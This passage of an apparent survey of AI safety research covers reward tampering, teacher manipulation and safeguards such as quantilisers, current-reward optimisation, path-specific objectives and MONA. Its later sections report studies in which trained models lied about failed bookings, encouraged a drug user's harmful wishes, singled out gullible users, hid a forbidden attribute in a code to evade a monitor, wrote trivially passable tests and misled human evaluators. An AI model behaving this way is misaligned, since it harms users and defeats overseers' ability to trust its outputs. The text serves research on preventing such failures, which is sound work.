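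A total limit of ln 10, or about 2.3, would still keep the robot's chance of taping the screen in the new house to at most 1 per cent, but it would leave the robot little room to improve on its owner. If the owner chooses between two good options by tossing a coin and the robot always picks the better one, each choice adds ln 2, or about 0.7, to the total, so three choices nearly use up the limit. A limit that lets the robot do better than its owner over thousands of decisions is therefore also large enough to let it tape the screen.

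Cohen, Hutter, Bengio and Russell (2024) argue in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that limiting a capable agent's Kullback–Leibler divergence from a trusted policy does not reliably control the agent if that policy is a Bayesian imitator. They also trained a language model with reinforcement learning under such a limit and found evidence that the problem could matter in practice, although the systems they could test were too weak to show the full failure their theory predicts.

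An imitator can avoid the problem by asking for help when it is unsure. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an imitator that keeps several plausible models of the teacher. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of them assigns it, and asks the teacher with the remaining probability. Suppose one model predicts that she mops with probability 0.7 and sweeps with probability 0.3, while another gives 0.5 to each. The imitator then mops with probability 0.5, sweeps with probability 0.3 and asks her with probability 0.2. After the move to the new house, it always asks if it considers both hypotheses about the tape plausible.

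This method limits how much more often a rare mistake can happen. As long as the true model is among the plausible ones, the imitator never takes an action on its own with a higher probability than the teacher would. If it asks her with probability θ, she may also take that action herself, so the action is at most 1 + θ times as likely as if she were acting alone. Since θ is at most 1, a trap that she enters once in a billion decisions has a probability of at most two in a billion at each step.

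Cohen pointed out in a forum discussion that the algorithm in Kosoy's 2019 paper has no such limit, since even an action that the advisor takes once in a billion decisions passes its check. Kosoy agreed, but expected the proof to extend easily to an advisor whose chance of taking a fatal action is much smaller than ε.

Even with a β-rational advisor, the agent's risk can be much larger than hers. Kosoy estimates that her chance of a fatal action at each step is at most roughly exp(−β), while the agent's risk over the whole horizon is at most roughly t^(2/3)/β. If β and t are both a million, her risk is practically zero, but the limit on the agent's risk is about 1 per cent. According to Kosoy, this is because Kosoy's agent has to do nearly as well as possible, even if its advisor does not, while Cohen's imitator only has to behave like the teacher.

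### How the mentor's own errors limit the guarantee

An agent can also do better than its mentor by maximising reward cautiously. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe a pessimistic agent that considers many models of the world. If it is 95 per cent pessimistic, it takes its most probable models until their probabilities add up to more than 95 per cent. It then evaluates each policy under whichever of these models is worst for that policy, and chooses the policy with the highest value.

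Suppose a robot has three models, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.36 and 0.04. If the models it considers must have a total probability above 95 per cent, the first two are enough. A new polish has a value of 0.9 under the first model and 0.4 under the second, while ordinary soap has values of 0.7 and 0.6. The polish is better on average, but the robot uses soap because its worst-case value is 0.6, compared with 0.4 for the polish. If the threshold is 97 per cent, the robot must also consider the third model. If both products are worth 0 under that model and the robot has no other options, it asks its mentor.

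The agent also asks the mentor to decide when the mentor seems likely to do better. At each step, it samples one model of the world and one model of the mentor according to their current probabilities. It uses these models to calculate how well the mentor would do, and hands over the decision if that value exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that its chance of asking approaches zero. They also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably never causes an event unless the mentor has already caused it while acting for the agent. This holds for any event in a class that the designers choose in advance, and the designers can make the probability as close to 1 as they like. They don't have to describe the event itself. For example, if nobody has ever taped the robot's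 screen, the robot will probably never be the first to do so.

The mentor's mistakes weaken this protection. If the owner tapes the screen once while acting for the robot, taping has a precedent, so the theorem no longer covers it and doesn't limit how often the robot may repeat her mistake. A quantiliser, by contrast, limits how often the agent repeats a rare mistake but doesn't rule out the first one. The pessimistic agent also needs far more computation than any real system could perform, although Cohen and Hutter hope that practical approximations will keep its main properties.

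They assume very little about the mentor, but rely on her not causing disasters by accident. They argue that avoiding a disaster this way is easier than recognising one in advance. We may trust a person not to accidentally take a complicated series of actions that ends in catastrophe, even if she would not recognise the danger when another agent started on the same series. This is a reason to let a mentor choose actions instead of only asking her to intervene when something looks wrong.

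Plaut and colleagues measure regret against the mentor, so her errors limit their guarantees too. In their work on avoiding catastrophe, the payoff at each step is the chance of surviving that step, and the product of the payoffs is the chance of surviving the whole task. Suppose the mentor has a one in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe at each step. Over 10,000 steps, her chance of surviving is 0.9999^10,000, or about 37 per cent. An agent with no regret can still have a 63 per cent chance of a catastrophe. To bring this down to 1 per cent, the mentor's risk at each step would have to be about one in a million.

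Later work by Plaut and colleagues on irreversible environments divides regret into two parts, one for ending up in worse states than the mentor would and one for taking worse actions than she would in a given state. They note that avoiding catastrophe doesn't guarantee a high reward, because some safe policies earn much more than others. But they prove that an algorithm that can avoid catastrophe in any situation must have other properties that lead to a high reward. Because the agent applies what it learns in one situation to similar ones, it may also repeat the mentor's mistakes there without asking her again.

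## Objectives that give the agent no reason to influence its teacher

Designers can change what the agent maximises so that it gains nothing by corrupting the feedback or the teacher. This is an alternative to limiting how far the agent may depart from its teacher's behaviour.

### Reward as evidence about a fixed goal

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proposed an agent that uses its rewards as evidence about a fixed goal. The goal is an unknown function u that gives the true reward u(s) of each state s. The agent starts with a probability C(u) for every candidate function and revises these probabilities when it observes a reward.

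This change achieves nothing by itself. Suppose a chess program considers two candidates. A lost game is worth −1 under the first, which has probability 2/3, and 1 under the second, which has probability 1/3. An undecided game is worth 0 under both. The program can lose on purpose and set its reward sensor to 1. It expects to see the 1 and conclude that losing is the goal, so it assigns this plan an expected value of 1, compared with 0 for an undecided game. Everitt and Hutter prove that such an agent always values its actions exactly as an ordinary reward maximiser does.

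They therefore restrict the agent's actions. For any state s, the agent can make two predictions:

- B(r | s), the probability that it will observe the reward r, taking any tampering into account
- C(r | s), the probability that the state is really worth r, given what it believes about the goal

The agent may take an action only if the two predictions agree for every reward, in every state the action could lead to. This rule forbids the chess program's plan because, once the program has lost and set its sensor to 1, it is certain to observe a 1, but the probability that a lost game is worth 1 is only 1/3.

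If the predictions agree, the agent cannot expect its observations to shift its beliefs about the goal in any particular direction. The value of an allowed action a is then

V(a) = Σ B(s | a) × C(u) × u(s),

where the sum runs over all states and all candidate functions. The observed reward has disappeared from the formula. Losing is now worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the program tries not to lose. It can still learn from the rewards it receives. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking for milk in a fridge. The decision to look is no evidence that there is any milk, but seeing milk is. The forbidden plan is like opening the fridge with a picture of milk in front of your eyes.

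Designers have to make the two predictions agree wherever the feedback channel is sound, but they don't have to list the ways an agent might tamper. Everitt and Hutter suggest working out C from a few states that engineers know to be sound. In a simulation with 20 states and 10 candidate functions, two well-chosen states were enough. An ordinary learner always went to a state where a faulty sensor showed the highest reward. In most versions of the simulation, the restricted agent could choose only among states with an intact sensor.

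The theorem covers a single action followed by a single reward, and it assumes that the teacher's judgement is correct when it enters the channel. It also removes only the motive for tampering, so the agent could still tamper by accident. For example, an undecided game with the sensor stuck at 0 passes the test, because the expected reward there is 0 anyway. Everitt and Hutter consider such accidents unlikely, since tampering usually takes deliberate effort.

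### Finding the motive in a diagram

A *causal influence diagram* helps designers find an unwanted motive before they build the agent. They draw the agent's decisions as squares, the rewards it maximises as diamonds and everything else as circles, and add arrows from causes to effects. For the cleaning robot, whose owner marks its work on a touch screen, the diagram contains three chains:

- action → dirt on the floor → mark → reward
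- action → owner's mood → mark → reward
- action → tape on the screen → mark → reward

*Agent Incentives* (2021) defines precisely when an agent has a motive to influence a variable. Suppose the agent follows an optimal policy, and we could set the variable to the value it would have had after some other action, while leaving the agent's actions unchanged. If this would change the expected reward under every optimal policy, the agent has an *instrumental control incentive* over the variable. This incentive is possible only if a chain of arrows leads from a decision through the variable to a reward. The robot may therefore have an incentive to control the dirt, its owner's mood and the tape.

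We can use the diagram to rule out an incentive, but not to prove that one exists. An arrow means only that one thing may affect another, so the chain through the owner's mood stays in the diagram even if this owner is immune to flattery. The robot would also benefit from dry weather, because people would bring in less mud, but no arrow leads from its actions to the weather, so it has no incentive to control the weather. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) likewise applies the idea of an incentive to control only to variables that the agent can influence.

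Two diagrams may predict the same outcomes for every policy, but *Agent Incentives* shows that only the one with the true causal structure identifies what the agent has a reason to control, so someone using the wrong diagram could miss an incentive.

### Judging plans by the present reward function

In their reward-tampering paper, Everitt and colleagues use these diagrams to compare several designs. They assume that a program, the *reward function*, turns information about the world into a reward. An agent can tamper with this program, tamper with the feedback that trains it, or feed the program false information.

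Their example is a grid where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants only diamonds, but the reward function at first wrongly rewards rocks. If the agent visits the user, the user corrects the function. The agent can also step on two tiles that switch the rewards for rocks and diamonds between 1 and −1. An ordinary agent sets both to 1 and collects everything.

One remedy, which goes back to work by Jürgen Schmidhuber, is *current-reward optimisation*. Let Rₜ be the reward function in force at step t. At step k, an ordinary agent maximises

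Rₖ₊₁(sₖ₊₁) + Rₖ₊₂(sₖ₊₂) + …,

while a current-reward agent judges all future states by the function it has now:

Rₖ(sₖ₊₁) + Rₖ(sₖ₊₂) + …

Suppose the cleaning robot could rewrite its reward function to give 1 for everything. An ordinary agent would expect a total reward of 100 from doing this and then spending 100 steps in a dirty room. A current-reward agent would expect 0, because it would still judge those steps by its current reward function, which gives 0 for a dirty room.

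The agent must also predict how it will act once its reward function has changed. If it realises that it will then follow the new function, it has a reason to protect the present one. In the grid, such an agent avoids the user and goes on collecting rocks. Designers can prevent this by having the agent plan as if its present function would guide all its later actions. The agent then has no reason to change the function or to protect it. It doesn't try to avoid the user, so the user corrects it and it collects diamonds. Everitt and colleagues think Q-learning agents may naturally behave this way.

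The proof requires two conditions. The reward function must affect the world only through the agent's actions, and the reward must depend only on the state of the world. The first condition fails if other people can read the reward function, because the agent might then change its reward function to convince them that it will cooperate.

Current-reward optimisation does not protect against false information. The robot would still hold a picture of a clean room in front of its camera if its current reward function rewarded this. The agent that ignores future changes also has no reason to seek a correction, so if the user stood far from its route, it would keep pushing rocks.

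### Learning a goal without being able to steer it

An agent could plan for corrections if its learning were uninfluenceable, meaning that it only discovers a goal that was already fixed. Everitt and colleagues describe two ways to build such an agent.

In *direct learning*, the agent maximises the intended reward function and treats the user's feedback as evidence about it. In the diagram, the feedback can affect the reward only through the agent's later decisions, so the agent can benefit from influencing the feedback only by making it more informative. In the grid, the agent visits the user as soon as possible.

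This removes the motive to falsify feedback, but an agent that wants more information might forcefully interrogate the user. The designers also have to specify how feedback depends on what the user really wants, because the agent never observes the intended rewards and so can't learn this from experience. The usual model, Boltzmann rationality, doesn't describe corrupted feedback, and an agent with a wrong model may dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative.

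The other approach is *counterfactual*: the agent predicts which reward function the user would have given it if it had followed a fixed, harmless policy, and maximises that function. The child whose goal was whatever the mother would say if asked had a goal of this kind. In the grid, the harmless policy could be to walk to the user and stay there. The agent predicts that the user would then have rewarded diamonds, so it collects diamonds, whatever happens to its actual reward function. It gains nothing by persuading the user, because its real actions cannot change what would have happened under the harmless policy.

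The designers no longer have to specify how feedback reflects the user's wishes, as long as the agent can learn how the user responds to events and the user would respond in the same way under the harmless policy. But the agent may ignore a real correction. Suppose the robot's floor polish gives its owner a rash, and she tells the robot to stop polishing. Under the harmless policy, the robot would never have polished the floor and she would never have complained, so the robot keeps polishing.

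Everitt and colleagues suggest letting the user replace the agent's learning process. The agent would judge its plans by its current learning process and ignore the possibility of that process changing, so it would have no reason to prevent a change. The user could then switch the agent to a process that simply follows her latest instruction.

### Rewarding beliefs instead of appearances

None of these designs stops an agent from feeding false inputs to its own reward function. In another version of the grid, the reward function counts the diamonds in the latest camera image of the goal area. The agent can attach small pictures of diamonds to the camera lens, and an ordinary agent covers the camera's whole view with them before it goes to the goal area.

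One of the two remedies Everitt and colleagues consider is a reward function that depends on all past actions and observations. Such a function could give a reward only if the agent took one step up, moved right and then stopped. This solves the problem in principle, but the designers would already have to know how to do the task.

The other remedy, which Bill Hibbard proposed in 2012, is to reward the agent for what it believes about the world. An agent that predicts what its camera will show has a reason to keep track of the real diamonds, because a picture of a diamond stuck on the lens can come off. The agent therefore knows that the diamond in the picture isn't real, so the picture doesn't increase its reward.

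The agent could now try to alter the model that produces its beliefs. Designers can remove this motive as before, by having the agent plan with its present model and ignore future changes to it. But the reward function must also interpret the beliefs correctly. One version of the model might represent 90 per cent confidence in the first of two possibilities as (0.9, 0.1), and another as (0.1, 0.9). If the agent switched from one version to the other, the same reward function would encourage the opposite behaviour. Everitt and Hutter had already pointed out that it is hard to define a goal in terms of an agent's internal states when these are opaque, as in a neural network.

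Under the assumptions of the reward-tampering paper, an agent that combines belief-based rewards with current-reward optimisation has no reason to tamper with its reward function or the information that goes into it. If the reward function wrongly values circling in the lagoon, as in the boat race, the agent will still do so.

### Giving no credit for effects on the teacher

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) extend this approach to any part of the world that designers don't want the agent to use as a means to an end, such as a teacher's beliefs or tastes. They call such a part *delicate* if it is hard to specify a reward for it and if deliberate attempts to influence it can easily do harm.

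Under a *path-specific objective*, the agent gets no credit for effects that run through the delicate part. To evaluate an action, it predicts how the delicate part would have developed after some default action. It then calculates its reward from this prediction and the real effects of its action on everything else.

For example, flattering the owner raises the cleaning robot's mark for a barely cleaned room from 0.3 to 0.9. If the owner's mood is the delicate part and the default is not to flatter her, the robot calculates its marks as if it had not flattered her. A barely cleaned room then gets 0.3 and a clean room gets 0.8, so the robot cleans the room properly.

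Farquhar and colleagues give an example in which an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns a reward of 1. A short path earns 10, but a person is blocking it, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent does so and earns 10. The path-specific agent calculates as if the person would stay on the short path whatever it did, so it takes the long one. But if the person is already in the river because of an accident, it takes the short path. It can therefore adapt to changes that it had no reason to cause, but it has no reason to help the person out of the water.

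Several other designs are special cases. Current-reward optimisation keeps the reward function as it is now, and counterfactual learning uses the one a harmless policy would have produced. Decoupled approval, where the teacher rates an action drawn separately from the one the agent takes, gets its default from the agent's own policy.

### What would the teacher have been like otherwise?

The designers need a default for the teacher's state, and Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to choose one. The designers can simulate how she would develop if the agent followed a trusted policy, write down a rule for how she tends to change on her own, or use her current state. Farquhar and colleagues consider the first the most principled, but it requires a good simulation of a person. The last is the easiest, but it leaves out any change of mind she would have had without the agent.

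It's also unclear which default would be neutral. If the robot did nothing for a month, its owner would be angry. If it cleaned every day, she would be content and might give the same room a different mark. The robot's objective depends on which version of the owner the designers choose.

Experiments usually cannot determine what the reward would have been. If the robot cleans a room, nobody can observe that clean room alongside the owner as they would have been had the robot acted differently. In general, the designers can calculate this combination only in a simulation or by making further assumptions.

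Even with a good default, an agent that has no incentive to influence its teacher may still affect her. Farquhar and colleagues call a delicate part *stable* if actions aimed at something else are unlikely to harm it. They compare this to a puzzle box that opens easily when pressed in the right spots but withstands random fumbling and even use as a mallet. A path-specific objective protects a teacher only if she is similarly stable.

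They tested the objective in a simulation where programs recommended ten types of article to ten types of user. Users who clicked on an article became more active, and all users grew more interested in whatever the programs showed them. Copies of the most successful programs regularly replaced the least successful ones. This favoured programs that made people's tastes more predictable. Tastes changed more slowly when the researchers treated them as delicate, and the recommendations remained about as accurate. All three kinds of default had similar effects.

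But people's tastes still changed. Even random recommendations altered them somewhat, and accurate ones altered them more, because they kept showing people topics they already liked. A worse side effect is that a program rewarded only for interesting a reader can radicalise him, if the articles that interest him most also happen to have that effect.

### When no version of a person has the final say

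Some influence on people is welcome. A tutor should change what a student believes, and a therapist may change what a patient wants. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines what an agent should maximise if its actions can change people's preferences.

Carroll and colleagues' *dynamic-reward Markov decision process* adds a person's state of mind θ to the state of the world s. Each state of mind has its own reward function, and the agent's actions can change both s and θ. A person may judge the same event differently in different states of mind, and the model does not specify which judgement should count.

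In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob initially values seeing one at −100, but seeing it turns him into a believer who values each further one at 100. If the system leaves him alone, he returns to his original state of mind.

Suppose leaving Bob alone is worth 0 and the system acts ten times. If each action counts as Bob judges it at the time, the first conspiracy theory it shows him is worth −100, and the next nine are worth 100 each because he has become a believer. The total is 800, so the system turns him into a believer. By his original standards, the same ten actions are worth −1,000, which is worse than leaving him alone, so no policy is best by both standards.

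Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a system could have in such a case.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | the person at each moment | it can pay to make people easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | the person at the end | earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial reward | the person at the start | it can lock people into their present views |
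| Natural-shifts reward | the person as he would have developed without the system | it gives up on improving this development and can still reward unwanted influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | the person at each moment, but the system must not change how his preferences develop | it may allow little except inaction |
| Myopic reward | the person at the next step only | it permits quick manipulation and makes the system less capable |
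| Privileged reward | one state of mind that the designers consider right | they have to choose it, and the system may still lead the person away from it |
| Unambiguous desirability | every state of mind the person could reach, each of which must find the policy at least as good as inaction | it may allow nothing except inaction |

The initial-reward objective gives the system no reason to change Bob's standards, which seems to protect him. But if he is already a believer when the system learns his preferences, it will keep him one, and convert him back if he ever changes his mind.

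The same objective can also drive people away from their initial preferences. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life. A system that serves his initial ambition makes him a poet and keeps him one, even though he values this life at −10 per step.

Carroll and colleagues' own proposal is unambiguous desirability. Among the policies that pass its test, the system picks one for which any alternative that is better for one state of mind is worse for another. This allows influence that a person would welcome in every state of mind. In Bob's case it allows only inaction, because in his original state of mind he objects to conspiracy theories.

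Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight objectives either can lead to unwanted influence or is too cautious to be practical. Their evidence comes from small constructed examples, which prove that an objective can fail but don't show how often it would. The system in these examples already knows all of a person's possible reward functions and how its actions affect them, so learning more about people would not solve the problem.

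We also cannot tell from the numbers which influence is legitimate. Carroll and colleagues note that the same numbers can fit a different story in which the influence seems desirable. If the system played Bob opera, which he disliked at first but came to love, many people would call that an education.

### How far ahead the agent should look

A shorter planning horizon removes some reasons to influence people. Carroll and colleagues prove this for a simple class of cases in which the agent can change a person's preferences once and never change them back. If the average real-time reward per step can be higher after the change than without it, a sufficiently long horizon makes the change worthwhile. Similarly, the cleaning robot taped its screen when it planned about 100 steps ahead but cleaned when it planned only about 20.

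But a short horizon can also encourage influence. Clickbait attracts clicks immediately but later makes people lose trust in the recommendations. A system that plans only one step ahead will therefore show clickbait, though a longer horizon may discourage it.

*MONA*, by researchers at Google DeepMind, combines a short horizon for the agent with a long one for the teacher. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". At each step, the agent learns to maximise only

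reward for this step + approval of this action,

where approval is the teacher's estimate of how much the action will help later. A teacher who expects clickbait to annoy people can therefore disapprove of it in advance. The teacher can take a long time over an estimate, and could even set up a prediction market or a research project, but must not base it on what actually happened after the action.

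The agent can learn long plans this way, but only if each step makes sense to the teacher. In the causal influence diagram, the agent has an incentive to control only the present step's state and reward, not later ones.

The researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote a program to pass them. It earned rewards for writing correct tests, however easy, and for passing them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write tests that were trivial to pass, such as tests that all had the same correct output. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on better tests it had not seen. With MONA, the measured reward was lower, but the programs did much better on those unseen tests.

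Suppose that easy and thorough tests both earn a reward of 1 at the first step, and that the program then earns 1 if the tests are easy and 0.5 if they are thorough. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours easy tests because they lead to a total reward of 2 rather than 1.5. MONA uses only the first step's reward to train that step, and this is 1 in both cases, so the training does not push the model towards easy tests, even if nobody notices that they are easy.

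In the second environment, a language model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided whether to accept it. Nationality affected how the loan would perform, and a monitor looked for any reference to it. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to pass on the nationality in a hidden code and use it in the decision. The third environment was the grid where an agent can obstruct a camera to collect the reward for a block more than once, and the agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning did so. Agents trained with MONA did not learn the exploit in either environment.

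The researchers designed all three environments to provoke such behaviour, and the two with language models have only two steps. They also found that exploits over several steps can return if the approval depends on outcomes. Approval with better foresight improved the agent's policy, but even noisy approval could work well.

MONA does not prevent exploits that take a single step, such as telling users what they want to hear. It may also make agents less capable, because they cannot learn a good strategy that the teacher does not understand. In a 2016 match, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that top players took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. Ordinary reinforcement learning can find such a move because the program learns from the result of the game, but a teacher who had to judge the move in advance would probably have rejected it.

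In January 2025, *MONA* advised against using the method on the systems of the time because they could do only limited harm. It proposed the method for future systems whose plans people can no longer evaluate, where a strategy that people don't understand may be either brilliant or disastrous.

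## What trained systems have done to the people and signals that grade them

Developers train language models on ratings from people, from programs that imitate people and from automatic tests. If a model can raise its rating without doing the task better, it may learn to do so, even without planning to. Training makes highly rated responses more likely, so a model can learn to flatter people the same way the boat learned to circle in its lagoon. A high rating alone therefore cannot show that a model set out to influence whoever rated it. We need other evidence for that, such as what the model writes before it acts.

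### Chatbots trained on their users' ratings

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots to please their users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, and used other language models to play the users. After each batch of conversations, they trained the chatbot on the highest-rated one-sixteenth as good examples and the lowest-rated one-sixteenth as bad ones, then repeated the process with new conversations.

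| Conversation | What raises the user's rating | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | to encourage the wish |
| Booking a ticket | not hearing that the booking failed | to claim success or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on a risky step, such as starting to smoke | taking the step, which the simulation makes pleasant | to leave out the drawbacks |
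| Politics | agreement | to agree with even the most extreme views |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme. It also appeared in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, so it was not specific to Llama.

The booking conversations are a case of deceptive inflation, because the user can't see that the booking tool has failed. In the therapy conversations, the user sees everything the chatbot does, but rewards what he wants to hear instead of what would help him. The advice conversations come closest to changing the teacher, because the chatbot influences what the user does, which affects his later ratings. Williams and colleagues still call all of this gaming rather than tampering, because in their view the chatbots exploited flaws in the users' ratings and did not change what users value in any deep or lasting way.

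Williams and colleagues built these flaws into the simulated users, so the experiment cannot measure how common such users are. They acknowledge that some details are also unrealistic; for example, the booking tool always fails. They argue that the results matter even if only a few real users reward harmful behaviour, and they tested this with a mixed population.

### Finding the susceptible users

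In the mixed population, susceptible therapy users rewarded encouragement and the others rewarded sound advice. The chatbot could read notes that described the susceptible users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent. Even when only 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful wishes while giving everyone else proper advice.

An example shows why training favours this. Suppose susceptible users rate encouragement 9 and sound advice 5, while other users rate encouragement 2 and sound advice 8.

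| Chatbot's policy | Average rating with 2% susceptible users |
|---|---|
| Encourage everyone | 2.14 |
| Give everyone sound advice | 7.94 |
| Encourage only the susceptible users | 8.02 |

Targeting susceptible users brings only a small gain here, but it brings some gain no matter how few of them there are, as long as the chatbot can recognise them.

Williams and colleagues tested whether the word "gullible" had prompted the harmful behaviour, using populations in which half the users were susceptible. In one version, the notes differed only in the users' favourite colours, red for susceptible users and blue for the others, and the chatbot learned the harmful behaviour even faster than before. In another version, both groups began with identical information, so the chatbot could only tell them apart by talking to them. It behaved harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations with susceptible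 users and in 20 per cent of conversations with the others. With the ratings in our example, encouraging a user raises the average rating once he seems more than 60 per cent likely to be susceptible, so some mistakes are to be expected.

A susceptible user resembles a corrupt state in a CRMDP, but the chatbot cannot seek out such users and stay with them, because it does not choose who writes to it. The harm is therefore confined to the 2 per cent of users who are susceptible, which limits the average loss but makes the problem harder to notice. The chatbot trained on this population did no worse than the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

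The remedies that Williams and colleagues tried were not very effective. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data, up to 75 per cent of the total, hardly reduced harmful behaviour in therapy conversations but improved scores on standard tests, so the chatbot looked safer than it was. Having another language model veto harmful conversations before training often helped. In the booking conversations, however, the chatbot stopped lying about the booking and learned to raise doubts about the trip instead, for example by mentioning the weather in New York. This happened even though the researchers had told the vetoing model that hiding errors was deceptive. The tampering detector in REALab failed in a similar way when an agent trained against it.

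The researchers asked a therapy chatbot to write down its reasoning before it answered, so they could look for signs of planning. The reasoning nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, and it often supported deceiving the user for his supposed benefit. In one case, the chatbot recommended methamphetamine to an addict and wrote in its reasoning that validating his beliefs would keep him coming back to therapy.

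This apparent plan to influence the user has other possible explanations. A model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reaches its answer. The prompt also contained repeated requests for deeper motives, and the chatbot had not written any reasoning during training. Williams and colleagues think it may have learned to justify whatever the training rewarded. The training covered only one or two turns of conversation. In exploratory experiments with up to ten turns, training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase significantly, so these experiments are a poor test of the theory that long planning horizons encourage manipulation.

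### Evaluators who accept wrong answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people judge what language models produced before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback. The models did two tasks with known right answers. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long text and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program. Correct judgements earned them more money.

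As is usual, the models trained on an automatic substitute for these people's judgements. For questions, the researchers tried two substitutes. One had learned from people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the responses of different models. For programs, the substitute gave a reward of 1 if the program passed the two simplest tests available. The correlation between this reward and the evaluators' judgements was 0.59, almost as high as the correlation of 0.63 between different evaluators' judgements.

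| Task and training reward | Rise in approval, percentage points | Wrong judgements, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After the models were trained, the evaluators approved more of their answers, although the models were hardly more often correct. In the first row, the evaluators' judgments were less accurate than chance.

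The evaluators' mistakes can't be explained by less effort, since they used the full three minutes for questions both before and after the model was trained, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model. Between 71 and 90 per cent of them, depending on the task and reward, made more mistakes with the trained model, so the effect did not come from a few gullible people. Wen and colleagues also trained models with the actual correct answers as the reward, and these models became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong. This is good evidence that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused the problem.

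The evaluators' comments show how the models misled them. Most people checked programs by writing a few simple tests. The trained model learned to write faulty programs that passed such tests and were harder to read, which made people rely on the tests even more. In one case, its program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 27 per cent of the benchmark's tests. The earlier model's program passed 58 per cent of the benchmark's tests, but was so clearly organised that people could easily find the error. When answering questions, the trained models made up more convincing evidence and contradicted themselves less.

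The models never encountered these evaluators during training, but they learned to exploit weaknesses that the substitute shared with people. This didn't require a plan to deceive anyone. Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that uses a model's internal activity. It was almost perfect at spotting bad code from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write it, but hardly better than guessing on the models in this study.

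Most models of a fallible teacher assume that serious mistakes are rarer than minor ones, or at least that mistakes don't depend on what the agent has learned. Here, training selected the answers that people were most likely to misjudge. Decoupled approval would not solve this, because an evaluator has to read an answer to rate it. A misleading argument then raises only the rating of the answer that contains it, a case that Uesato and colleagues' proof excludes. More time might help, but Wen and colleagues did not test whether people with more time or expertise would be harder to mislead.

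### A flattering update to ChatGPT

ChatGPT showed similar behaviour with real users in April 2025, after OpenAI released a new version of its GPT-4o model. The new version flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days after completing the release.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the GPT‑4o update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. Its earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the flattery to too much attention to short-term feedback.

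OpenAI's account is weaker evidence about cause than the two experiments. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and described no test that separates the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes, which included new ways of using memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. Memory also seemed to make flattery worse in some cases.

Before the launch, OpenAI let a small number of users try the new version, and they liked it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it because of the positive signals from users. OpenAI had no specific test for flattery at this stage.

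The trial measured success partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal that the update had added to training. If users reward flattery, both the training and the trial will favour a flattering model, so the trial was not an independent check. The expert testers were more independent, and OpenAI later wrote that it should have paid more attention to them. It also committed to blocking future launches over such concerns even when users' ratings look good.

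### How persuasive AI systems can be

The chatbots in these cases influenced people because training rewarded the results. How well an AI system could change people's minds if it tried is a separate question. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and Hewitt, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. The experiments compared AI systems with ordinary people, winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and debaters from world championships.

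The AI systems were reliably more persuasive than the experts, even when the experts could choose their issues, research them in advance, practise for hours and earn £1,000 bonuses. This seems to be mainly because AI systems supply more information faster. When the researchers limited an AI system to human speed and human-length messages, coached experts could match it.

These were persuasion contests, so they measure ability but don't test whether a model would try to influence its own teacher. They still matter for remedies that depend on a person judging arguments. If persuasion depends largely on the amount of information, longer one-sided entries in Kosoy's diary are more dangerous. Limiting how much the agent may write would address this more directly than banning unfamiliar arguments.

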